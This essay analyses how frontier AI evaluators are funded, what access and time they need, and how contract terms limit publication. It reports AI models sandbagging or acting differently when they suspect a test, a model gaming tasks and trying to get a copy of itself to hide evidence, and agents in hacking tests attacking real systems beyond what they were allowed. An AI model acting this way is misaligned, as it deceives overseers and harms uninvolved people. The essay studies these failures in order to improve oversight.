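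| Arrangement | Expected loss from an honest report | Expected loss from a softened report |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses the reviewer, 5% chance of exposure | 200 | 50 |
| Random assignment, 5% chance of exposure | 0 | 50 |
| Developer chooses the reviewer, 25% chance of exposure | 200 | 250 |

Under random assignment, honesty costs the reviewer less than dishonesty because the developer can no longer punish the reviewer by taking its business elsewhere. A 25% chance of exposure has the same effect, even if the developer still chooses the reviewer. With these numbers, honesty and dishonesty cost the reviewer the same when the chance of exposure is 20%.

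Heavier penalties could in principle also make honesty the more profitable choice, but if the chance of exposure stayed at 5%, exposure would have to cost the evaluator more than 4,000, or 40 years of fees from this client. A small evaluator would go bankrupt long before it had paid that much, so raising the chance of detection makes more sense for small organisations.

The calculation also applies to unpaid evaluators, for whom access to the next model takes the place of fees, though few reviewers would reason this way consciously. A reviewer can soften the findings by dropping an awkward test or calling a worrying result preliminary, and may sincerely believe the choice was reasonable. Some psychologists have argued that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial however hard they try. The Gujarat results are more encouraging, because the same firms became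 more honest when the incentives changed.

### How AI evaluators are funded

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, and outsiders ran the other 166 or so. The same few outside evaluators appeared in several developers' cards, and some of them took money from developers whose models they helped evaluate. A small group of philanthropic, corporate and government funders recurred more often than chance would explain. The study could trace only disclosed funding. It also didn't test whether financial ties changed any findings, and nobody has yet run an experiment like the one in Gujarat to test this for AI evaluators.

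The best-known evaluators disagree about whether to take developers' money. METR gets most of its income from donations and a small part from a contract to advise the European AI Office, the EU body that enforces its rules for general-purpose models. It has accepted no funding from AI companies, and according to METR's *Why donate?* it also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept free use of the companies' models, which it calls "significant free tokens", for its evaluations, research and engineering. This use would otherwise be a large expense, and a developer could stop providing it. METR promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it cannot remove.

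Apollo Research, by contrast, asks developers to pay a fair market price. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it argues that evaluation should grow into an established industry in which people are paid properly. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the outcome, takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation. It also turns down work that would misrepresent its research. The case for fees is partly practical, since in December 2024 Apollo Research (2024) was still looking for philanthropists who would commit millions of dollars on a recurring basis, and its leaders were spending much of their time on fundraising.

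In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and had raised money from investors. It reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of its funders and is allowed to put the mission first. That seat went to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has publicly criticised OpenAI. Apollo also set up a separate team to sell tools that monitor AI agents, with priority for companies at the forefront of building or using them, which could include the developers whose models it evaluates. A developer that bought both services would have a second contract it could withdraw after a bad report, as Enron had with Andersen. Apollo's published rules cover grants and investments from such developers but do not mention product sales. Apollo could close this gap by refusing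 to sell monitoring tools to any company it evaluates, though it would lose some of its most obvious customers.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors in money, free use of its models, or both, though some decline. The company says payment never depends on the results, but it still decides whom to invite next time. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues see a risk in this kind of dependence on the developer. They would give public bodies a larger part in designing tests where the risk is serious and neither companies nor private evaluators have the right incentives.

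### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath shows what can go wrong when a developer pays for the test itself. The research group Epoch AI built this benchmark, a standard set of problems for comparing models, from new and unpublished mathematics. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with less than 2% for earlier models (Fortune, 2025). The public learned the same day that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

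Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and their solutions. Epoch planned to withhold the solutions to a set of 50, but it was still finishing that set when it published the explanation. Epoch could test any company's model on the benchmark and publish the results. It needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else, and it needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. Before announcing the benchmark in November, Epoch asked to disclose OpenAI's involvement, but it received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement.

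A contractor who had worked on the project made the complaint public in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the post said that the more than 60 mathematicians who had written problems did not know of OpenAI's role. Epoch's contract only partly explains this, because it allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Epoch admitted that it should have done so more systematically and promised to disclose sponsorship and access to data from the outset in future.

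None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. Epoch said it had a verbal assurance that OpenAI would not train its models on the problems. But outsiders could not check the assurance, and a company that can see the answers can gain an advantage without training on them, for instance by noticing which kinds of problem its model gets wrong. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. The first figure could still be accurate, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version of the model, probably with more computing power, and Epoch used a slightly different set of problems. But the gap between the results shows why someone other than the sponsor should repeat an important test.

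FrontierMath measured mathematical skill, so a high score was good publicity. A developer would usually want a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, and advance knowledge of the answers would be more worrying. The sponsor of a safety benchmark should therefore let the evaluator own it and name the sponsor from the first day, and should keep a large part of the answers secret from every developer.

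### Donors, old colleagues and effective altruism

Evaluators funded by philanthropy don't need developers' fees, but they depend on donors, and there are few large ones. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support* records a single grant of $2,178,700. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an online essay, estimates that this one funder, now called Coefficient Giving, has supplied 30 to 40% of all tracked funding for AI safety research. The estimate is rough and covers much more than evaluation. Public authorities also rely on donors. Founders Pledge, which directs entrepreneurs' donations, describes a $200,000 grant for a team working on behalf of the European AI Office to test AI models' ability to manipulate people.

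Donor funding can end suddenly. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a large donor to AI safety, collapsed in November 2022, ending roughly $32 million a year in grants, according to the same essay. Donors can also own shares in the companies under review. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences and donors who follow the recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Jaan Tallinn, the fund's main backer, led that round. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, also invested in it. The rule on METR's donation page covers employees of AI companies and does not mention investors. No evidence shows that any of these donors has tried to influence a finding, but an account of who pays a reviewer should include the donors' investments.

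People also move between developers and evaluators. Curi reports that METR's founder came from OpenAI and that an Anthropic employee recently left for METR. METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Curi also reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined only after the investigation had ended.

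AI companies and safety officials defend such movement by saying that the field has always been small and that former employees of developers are well suited to evaluating models. Former employees do have the skills, and a rule that excluded everyone who had worked at a developer would leave few people able to do the job. Koivula and Tlaie point out two more specific risks: former employees often hold shares that they cannot sell for some time, and an evaluator may hope for a job at the company under review. Apollo's rule on financial interests covers the shares. Sarbanes-Oxley offers a model for handling job prospects. It generally bars an audit firm from auditing a company for a year after a member of the audit team becomes one of that company's senior financial managers.

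Critics of effective altruism usually have the opposite worry, that reviewers who already believe AI could end humanity will find danger wherever they look. Evaluators with such views do have a reason to look hard, and their donors may reward alarming results. But alarming results can also help developers, because they advertise a powerful model. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht argues that developers have encouraged somewhat scary findings to their own advantage by choosing which evaluators get access and which results to feature in system cards. He thinks this exposes evaluators to suspicion of collaborating in the companies' publicity.

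A reviewer's beliefs and former employer are reasons to have someone with different beliefs and a different background repeat the test, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, but they do not show that a particular finding is wrong. Others can repeat a test only if evaluators publish enough detail about their methods and developers give access to more than one group of evaluators.

### Other ways to choose and pay reviewers

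Most reform proposals would either stop developers from choosing their reviewers or make a lenient report risky for the reviewer. The simplest proposal is a common fund, which would also be the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this would be about $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to what large American companies pay for a financial audit. A non-profit would run the fund, decide who is qualified, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period.

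The fund would stop developers from paying reviewers directly, but two problems would remain. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, which the developers control, to bring the founding members together and provide the first money, so the developers could shape the fund before it started work. And if contributions were voluntary, an angry developer could stop paying. A compulsory levy would prevent that, as would an irrevocable payment like the one Meta made to its Oversight Board's trust, but neither would oblige a developer to give the chosen assessor access.

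Governments could instead license private verifiers. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", in which the state sets the safety outcomes it wants and developers must buy oversight from licensed private regulators. The idea is that private bodies understand the technology better than legislators do and can update their rules faster, while competition keeps them efficient. Several American bills build on this proposal. But AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers under these schemes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois' SB 315 similarly requires large developers to retain their own outside auditor each year.

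Gujarat's auditors were also licensed, and the regulator could revoke their certificates, yet 29% of their readings were false. Competition made this worse because plants could shop for the cheapest favourable report. Licensing works better if the government assigns the verifiers and pays someone to repeat part of their work, but then the government needs staff who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one. Hadfield's proposal is meant to spare governments much of that burden.

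Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a third arrangement in July 2026. He wants a US-led standards body for advanced AI, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers and is funded mainly by their fees and fines. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), citing CNN, reports that by September leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test models before release. No single developer could dismiss such a body, which is an advantage over a private contract. But the largest developers could together keep its budget small or its standards lenient, and they could write rules that smaller rivals struggle to afford. FINRA is partly protected from this because brokers who deal with the public must join and the Securities and Exchange Commission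 supervises it. An AI body funded the same way would lack this protection unless it had compulsory membership and a public supervisor. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testing also needs measurement standards and a duty to repair faults.

Elon Musk has suggested that competing developers test one another's models. Rivals would have a strong incentive to find faults, but they might exaggerate them, and each company would have to show its unreleased model to competitors, who would have an interest in copying it.

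The last proposal is to make developers buy liability insurance. AI Frontiers favours this because an insurer risks its own capital on its judgment. If it overlooks a danger, it pays for the accident, so no regulator is needed to expose the mistake. Germany offers an encouraging precedent. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery there in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the first of the TÜV organisations, whose inspections now range from cars to medical devices.

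Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn what made them dangerous, and one explosion did not set off others. Koivula and Tlaie warn that AI risks may be systemic and global, and that insurance will only give the right incentives if the law makes developers pay for the harm they cause. An insurer also can't lose more than its capital, so it has little reason to care whether a catastrophe would cost that much or a hundred times as much. Insurers can also misjudge risks when their own capital is at stake. Before the 2008 crisis, the insurer AIG sold protection against losses on mortgage securities, badly underestimated the risk, and needed a government rescue. Insurance seems best suited to accidents that are fairly common and easy to trace, such as a faulty AI agent deleting a customer's data. It is much weaker against the rare disasters that worry safety researchers most.

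None of these arrangements is likely to be ready for the American companies that have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026. A company that has to choose and pay its own auditor can still adopt parts of them. It can have independent directors choose the auditor, appoint the auditor for several years, and give up the right to cancel because of a finding. It can also publish the fee and any other business between the two, and pay a second team, chosen by someone else, to repeat a random share of the auditor's tests. In the invented example, if the chance of exposure stays at 5%, honesty costs the auditor less on average than dishonesty once the chance of losing the client falls below 10%.

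## What access and how much time a reviewer needs

A reviewer of a frontier AI developer can examine only what the company agrees to show, whereas Gujarat's auditors could measure a factory's emissions directly by putting a probe into its chimney. Even an honest, well-paid reviewer can miss a danger if given the wrong version of the model or too few days to examine it.

How much access a reviewer needs depends on the claim they have to check. Verifying that a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a bomb takes much less access than verifying that a model has no hidden aims. Developers are often vague about their claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A reviewer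 should therefore get the claim in writing before negotiating over access.

### From the public model to the company's records

Testing the public model shows what an ordinary customer can currently get it to do, which is enough to check whether it refuses certain requests. But this testing happens too late to prevent a release, and companies limit how many requests a customer can send, so a tester may get too few results. A refusal also reveals little about ability, because the model may be able to do what it refuses to do.

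To find out what a model can do, a reviewer needs a version without its usual safeguards. The developer can supply a "helpful-only" model, which was never trained to refuse requests, and can switch off the classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. The reviewer can then check a claim such as "this model could not give much help to someone making a biological weapon, even if the safeguards failed". Safeguards do fail. The UK's AISI found a single attack pattern that got OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden material across a whole set of malicious hacking requests, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). A thorough reviewer therefore also needs the version with safeguards on, to test the safeguards themselves.

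Frontier models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and customers often see only a summary. The raw text helps a reviewer check whether a model is sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for this by letting the model learn that high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its abilities. The model still answered almost every question correctly, but in 52% of these runs its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test of its alignment. None of the comparison runs showed such signs. Without the reasoning, Apollo would have seen only the high scores. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo these reasoning traces since GPT-5.

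A reviewer can have partial or full access to a model's internal workings. Partial access, which researchers call "grey-box", may include permission to fine-tune the model (train it further on the reviewer's own examples) and to see its log-probabilities, which show how likely it was to choose each possible next word. Fine-tuning can bring out an ability that safety training suppressed but didn't remove, so a reviewer can use it to check whether a dangerous ability is really absent. With full, or "white-box", access, a reviewer can also read and change the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. A reviewer needs white-box access to check a claim that the model is not concealing anything, although the methods for interpreting activations are still imperfect.

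Testing a finished model can't settle claims about how a company made it. The company may say that it removed certain material from the training data, or that it never used the model's written reasoning to train it. The second claim matters to anyone who relies on that reasoning, because such training may teach a model to hide what it is doing. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discovered that several software faults had caused it to train on written reasoning by accident in a fraction of its training runs. An outsider with access only to the model's answers would have had little chance of noticing.

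Finally, a claim such as "we followed our release procedure" is about what people did. Documents show what the procedure was, but a reviewer often has to interview staff to find out whether anyone skipped a step.

### Two scales for comparing reviews

A company that promises "deep access" could mean almost any of this. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't spell out what that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, tried to fill the gap with three levels, each of which combines access to the model, information about it, and time:

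- **AL1** is black-box access for at least 20 working days. It includes early checkpoints, the model without safeguards and its raw reasoning, along with basic facts about the training data and the safeguards. They suggest it for minor updates and low-risk models.
- **AL2** adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and a detailed description of how the company ran its own tests. It suits a model that is much more capable than the last one.
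- **AL3** adds full access to the internal workings, a breakdown of the training data, the company's complete internal test reports and more than 20 working days. It suits a model whose release depends on the evaluators' results.

AL1 includes more access than the term "black-box" suggests, and companies have often given less than AL1. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. Charnock and colleagues believe that frontier developers could already offer AL2 without much risk to security. They knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model, though they relied on public information and could have missed a private arrangement. The evaluators whom OpenAI has since agreed to embed may get closer to white-box access.

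More of one kind of access only partly makes up for a lack of another. An evaluator with only a week won't get through a thousand pages of documentation. Even with the complete training data, an evaluator may miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. Backdoors are much easier to find with access to the model's internal workings.

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, which measure how far a reader can rely on an audit of the company. A reviewer who spent six weeks with one model's weights could have AL3 access and still know nothing about a riskier model that the company uses internally.

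| Assurance level | Duration | What the auditors get | Rough cost | Feasible from (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks | Several versions of one model, its reasoning, a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already feasible |
| 2 | Months | Grey-box access, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
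| 3 | Several years | White-box access to all models, records of computing use, any staff member or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections, several separate audit teams | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues admit that the costs are very uncertain. They recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Auditors at the third level would compare a company's statements with records of its computer use, so they could detect a large undisclosed training run.

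Six American companies have promised to hire auditors. To assess internal controls properly, those auditors would need the second level of access, which includes decision records and interviews.

### How much time is enough

Suppose a reviewer runs n independent trials of a model and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. At any higher rate, the reviewer would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

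If the reviewer can run 100 trials a day, the bound falls as follows:

| Days of testing | Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 | 1% |
| 5 | 500 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 30 | 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 failures a day if customers gave the model a million similar tasks a day.

The figure of 100 trials a day is an illustration. A computer can send a model thousands of short questions in an hour, but a trial in which the model works on a software project takes much longer, and somebody may have to read what it did. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, for example, the model at first appeared to manage tasks that would take a person about 13 hours. When people reviewed the runs, they found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the test, and the estimate dropped to about 6 hours.

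The trials also need to be independent and to resemble the situations that the claim is about. Asking the same question 300 times mostly shows how the model answers that question. Writing varied tasks and checking that each one can be solved take time. Access to log-probabilities can speed up some of the work. For example, a reviewer can read off the probability that a model answers "yes" to a question instead of asking it a thousand times.

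Computing power can limit a review as much as time does. OpenAI reports that when AISI raised the budget for a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. A reviewer with two months but a small token budget could badly underestimate what a determined attacker could do with the same model.

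When METR tested OpenAI's o3 in the spring of 2025, it had about three weeks before the release and used fairly simple software to let the model act as an agent. OpenAI had not yet begun to share raw reasoning with evaluators. METR called the evaluation preliminary and said that more effort would probably have produced higher scores. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only the obvious problems, since they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

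The developer may keep changing the model during a longer test. Evaluators can therefore start on an early checkpoint and reserve the last few days to repeat the most important tests on the version the company intends to release.

### When the model can tell that it is being tested

The 3/n bound assumes that a model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. But a model might misbehave in 5% of real tasks, yet recognise 98% of tests and behave well in those. Its failure rate in testing would be 0.1%, and a reviewer running 300 trials would have a 74% chance of seeing no failures. The reviewer would then report an upper bound of 1%, a fifth of the model's failure rate in real tasks. If the model recognised every test, even a million trials would find no failures. *The limits of black box evaluations*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same point with a hypothetical model that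 handles every test question in a separate part of itself, so its answers reveal nothing about how the rest of it would behave.

There is evidence that real models behave differently when their reasoning raises the possibility of a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI in which researchers edited o3's reasoning. When they removed passages about possibly being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in other runs, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The effect is partial, but easily large enough to make a bound of 1% or 0.1% meaningless. The experiment required altering the model's reasoning, which ordinary black-box access does not allow.

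A reviewer who reads only a model's reasoning will miss any suspicion of being tested that the model doesn't write down. When Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model, it found signs of unwritten test awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned it in only 0.8%. This is why Apollo Research wants evaluators to get activations by default wherever they have reason to suspect sandbagging or test awareness. It also asks for raw reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and the use of any tool the developer has for suppressing a model's awareness of being tested. When Anthropic used such a tool on Mythos Preview and another of its models, some kinds of bad behaviour became more common.

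Apollo sells these evaluations, so it stands to gain from better access, but its argument is sound because collecting more answers doesn't help if the test itself changes them. White-box access lets a reviewer test how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, rather than rely on an assumption. It isn't a complete solution, because a tool that suppresses this awareness may also change other things about the model, and the resulting behaviour is not necessarily what customers would see. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out that a developer who gets this wrong and underestimates what a model can do may release it without the safeguards and monitoring it needs.

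### METR's Frontier Risk Report

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. This was the broadest access that several developers have given one outside organisation at the same time. METR examined whether AI agents used inside the companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but couldn't have made such an operation very hard to stop.

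Each of the four companies gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, along with non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI inside the company, and how quickly the technology was improving. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the companies privately reported cases in which their agents had misbehaved. METR also learned enough about the models' design to conclude that the models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, and it received statements that the companies had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible.

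METR could test the models itself, but it had to take statements about training largely on trust. Anthropic later discovered that it had trained on reasoning by accident. That doesn't contradict the statements, because the training wasn't intended, but it shows that a statement about intentions does little to rule out mistakes. Next time METR could ask for a sample of the training records, which might reveal mistakes the company doesn't know about.

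Before releasing any non-public evidence, METR wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its confidential facts METR could disclose, and could have the others removed or made anonymous. After that, METR wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their comments.

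This gave METR more editorial freedom than some of its earlier agreements, which required it to submit reports for approval. But readers still have to rely on its judgement about what is missing, because METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It also says that it was slow to challenge redactions, partly to keep good relations with the companies, and that it avoided comparing them.

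The agreement also let any company leave quietly at any point before it approved the use of its information. If a fifth company had started and then withdrawn, the public might never have known. METR offered this option to persuade companies to join, which was probably reasonable for a pilot with no precedent. In a regular review it would be a serious weakness, because the company with the worst results would have the most reason to leave. METR now also lists Amazon among the companies in its pilots, so it may no longer need to offer such easy terms.

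### Leaks and how to prevent them

Developers have good reasons to worry about giving outsiders access. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the complete weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. More limited access can also leak secrets. Researchers have worked out details of a model's architecture from its log-probabilities, and an evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally pass on what they learned at one.

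The most detailed guide to these risks is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026). They wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google and contributions from 39 experts. Their matrix rates most combinations of access type and security risk as low, medium or high. A high rating means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access. The table below gives the high ratings for the main types of access and some of the remedies Hurel and colleagues suggest.

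| What the evaluator can use | Risks rated high | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Getting round the safeguards | Time-limited testing, an agreed way to report flaws |
| Internal workings, to read | Theft of the model, accidental exposure | A secure environment that data cannot leave, logged sessions, screening of staff |
| Internal workings, to change | Tampering, removal of safeguards, use for attacks, access that outlasts the test | Isolated fine-tuning, vetting of evaluators, accounts that expire automatically |
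| Training data | Copying the company's methods, accidental exposure | Access only to what the task requires, tools that block data leaks |
| Test data and results | Accidental exposure | Secure storage, security training, a duty to report incidents |
| The computers that run the model | Stolen passwords, access that outlasts the test | Hardware security keys, minimal permissions, a checklist for closing accounts |

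Most of these remedies are routine in other industries, and many cost little. The ratings rest largely on expert judgement, because companies disclose few incidents. None of Hurel and colleagues' examples involves a contracted evaluator stealing or leaking a frontier model. The LLaMA leak comes closest, and it happened after Meta had handed out copies of the weights, which a reviewer seldom needs. Developers can let evaluators study a model's internal workings on the company's own servers or premises, so that the weights never leave. The risk of theft is therefore a weak reason to refuse white-box access altogether, though it does justify taking time to set it up properly. If a company refuses access without an adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors may do.

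Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its next model on them. This was the worry about OpenAI's access to FrontierMath. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, therefore argue for arrangements that protect both sides. One option is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer where the test can be run on the model without either party seeing the other's material. Anthropic and AISI have tried this, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use. Google DeepMind announced its own pilot in August 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say it uses cryptographically secure environments. Until the technology can handle the largest models, a contract that forbids the developer to log or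 read the evaluators' questions is a cheaper but weaker protection.

### Tests that harm outsiders

RUSI's experts focused on accidents and on people who misuse their access, and largely set aside the possibility that the model itself would misbehave. Model misbehavior became the more urgent problem two months after their report appeared.

In late July 2026 AISI was testing how well several models could hack. It had switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability and deliberately connected them to the internet. According to Out-Law News, it had not explicitly told them what they were forbidden to do there. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. AISI found that in 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's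 GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, according to a passage from AISI's report in Schneier (2026), *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*.

The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm, according to its technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Incident Report*. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had begun on 25 July and continued for up to three days before anyone intervened.

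On 30 July Anthropic also disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests, after an outside evaluator had left an internet connection open by mistake. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Meta reported break-ins during testing that summer too. These tests put people at risk who had never agreed to take part, so the security of a test concerns more than the developer and the evaluator.

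Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, and briefly its own. Before resuming, it asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards against hacking to commit to these practices:

- Run the test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only outside connection is to the model. Check this before every evaluation.
- Have the model look for ways out of the sandbox beforehand, under close human supervision and with no internet access.
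- Confirm that the task can be solved, because agents often respond to an impossible task by looking for a way around it.
- State in every prompt which targets and actions are allowed. Write "you should not access the internet", since the claim "you do not have internet access" may turn out to be false.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic as the test runs, and stop it if the model goes beyond what the prompt allows.

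Anthropic says it follows the same rules in its own tests. The sandbox and live monitoring are probably the most important of them. The company's preliminary investigation found that its model had been willing to take harmful actions on the real internet to solve the task, and a model like that may not keep to written limits.

The rules have drawbacks for reviewers. Building and monitoring a secure sandbox takes skilled staff, which a small evaluator may not have. A sealed environment also looks less like the real world, so the model may more easily recognise that it is being tested. Some tests need internet access, and for those Anthropic wants to decide with the evaluator whether they can reliably stop a run that goes wrong. This gives the developer some influence over the reviewer's methods. The demand is reasonable for an unreleased model that can attack real computers, but the agreement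 should limit the developer's say to containment and leave the choice of tasks and the scoring to the evaluator. It should also extend the testing period by the length of any pause. Otherwise a developer that pauses testing in the last weeks before a launch, even for good reasons, could leave the reviewer no time to finish.

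## Contract terms on secrecy, publication and retaliation

An evaluator can have excellent access and still lack the right to publish what it finds. In June 2026, METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and disclosed at the start that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a promise to keep the other side's information secret. Because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post before publication.

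METR explained in a footnote that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI, under which OpenAI would check the post for confidential information and intellectual property but would not judge its conclusions about safety. METR says the review did not change the post's conclusions or tone. METR was also free to publish anything that depended only on information that had since become public, but OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

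That right may well have covered METR's most important conclusions. METR had tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, in one case by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and over 270 hours, far beyond what its tasks can reliably measure, if it counted cheating as success. METR trusted neither number. It still concluded, partly from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. METR's view of the model's alignment drew on incidents that OpenAI had reported, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to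 conceal evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing conclusions drawn from any of this material that was not public.

Nothing suggests that OpenAI used the right. But a right to block findings in secret makes a reassuring report less informative. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in five has a serious problem, and that an evaluator finds the problem four times out of five and never raises a false alarm. If the evaluator publishes everything, a clean report lowers the chance of a serious problem from 20% to about 5%. If the developer secretly blocks half of the bad findings, a clean report lowers it only to 13%. If the developer blocks all of them, the chance stays at 20% and the report adds no information. Letting the evaluator announce that the developer has blocked something restores most of the lost information, because a clean report without such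 an announcement again means a chance of about 5%.

METR defends NDAs because it thinks developers should be able to share technical details with outsiders who will keep them confidential. It also thinks developers may reasonably check a report for accidental disclosures. This seems right, since METR would have learned much less without an NDA. But OpenAI's legal right was much broader than the check both sides intended. A month earlier, METR had published its Frontier Risk Report, which OpenAI and the other participating companies had no right to approve. Readers therefore have to check the terms of each review, even when they know the evaluator and the company.

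### AEF-1 and the open letter

Evaluators have begun to agree on common terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, publishes a standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for their work. The Forum lists three early examples of the standard's use: METR's Frontier Risk Report, a mental-health evaluation by Transluce, and the published principles of SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks. Evaluators can use AEF-1 as a template for disclosing the terms they worked under, as Transluce plans to do in its report on OpenAI.

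A shared standard such as AEF-1 helps evaluators bargain with developers. If only one evaluator insists on the right to publish, a developer can hire another, but this is harder when the few organisations with the necessary skills all insist on it. But AEF-1 is voluntary, so a developer can still look for an evaluator that has not adopted it.

The Forum's open letter of 18 September 2026 asks for more, because an embedded evaluator sees more of the company and depends more on its goodwill. Its five conditions are:

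1. Evaluators are independent of the company, keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with expertise in different risks. It lets them say where they disagree with one another or with its own staff.
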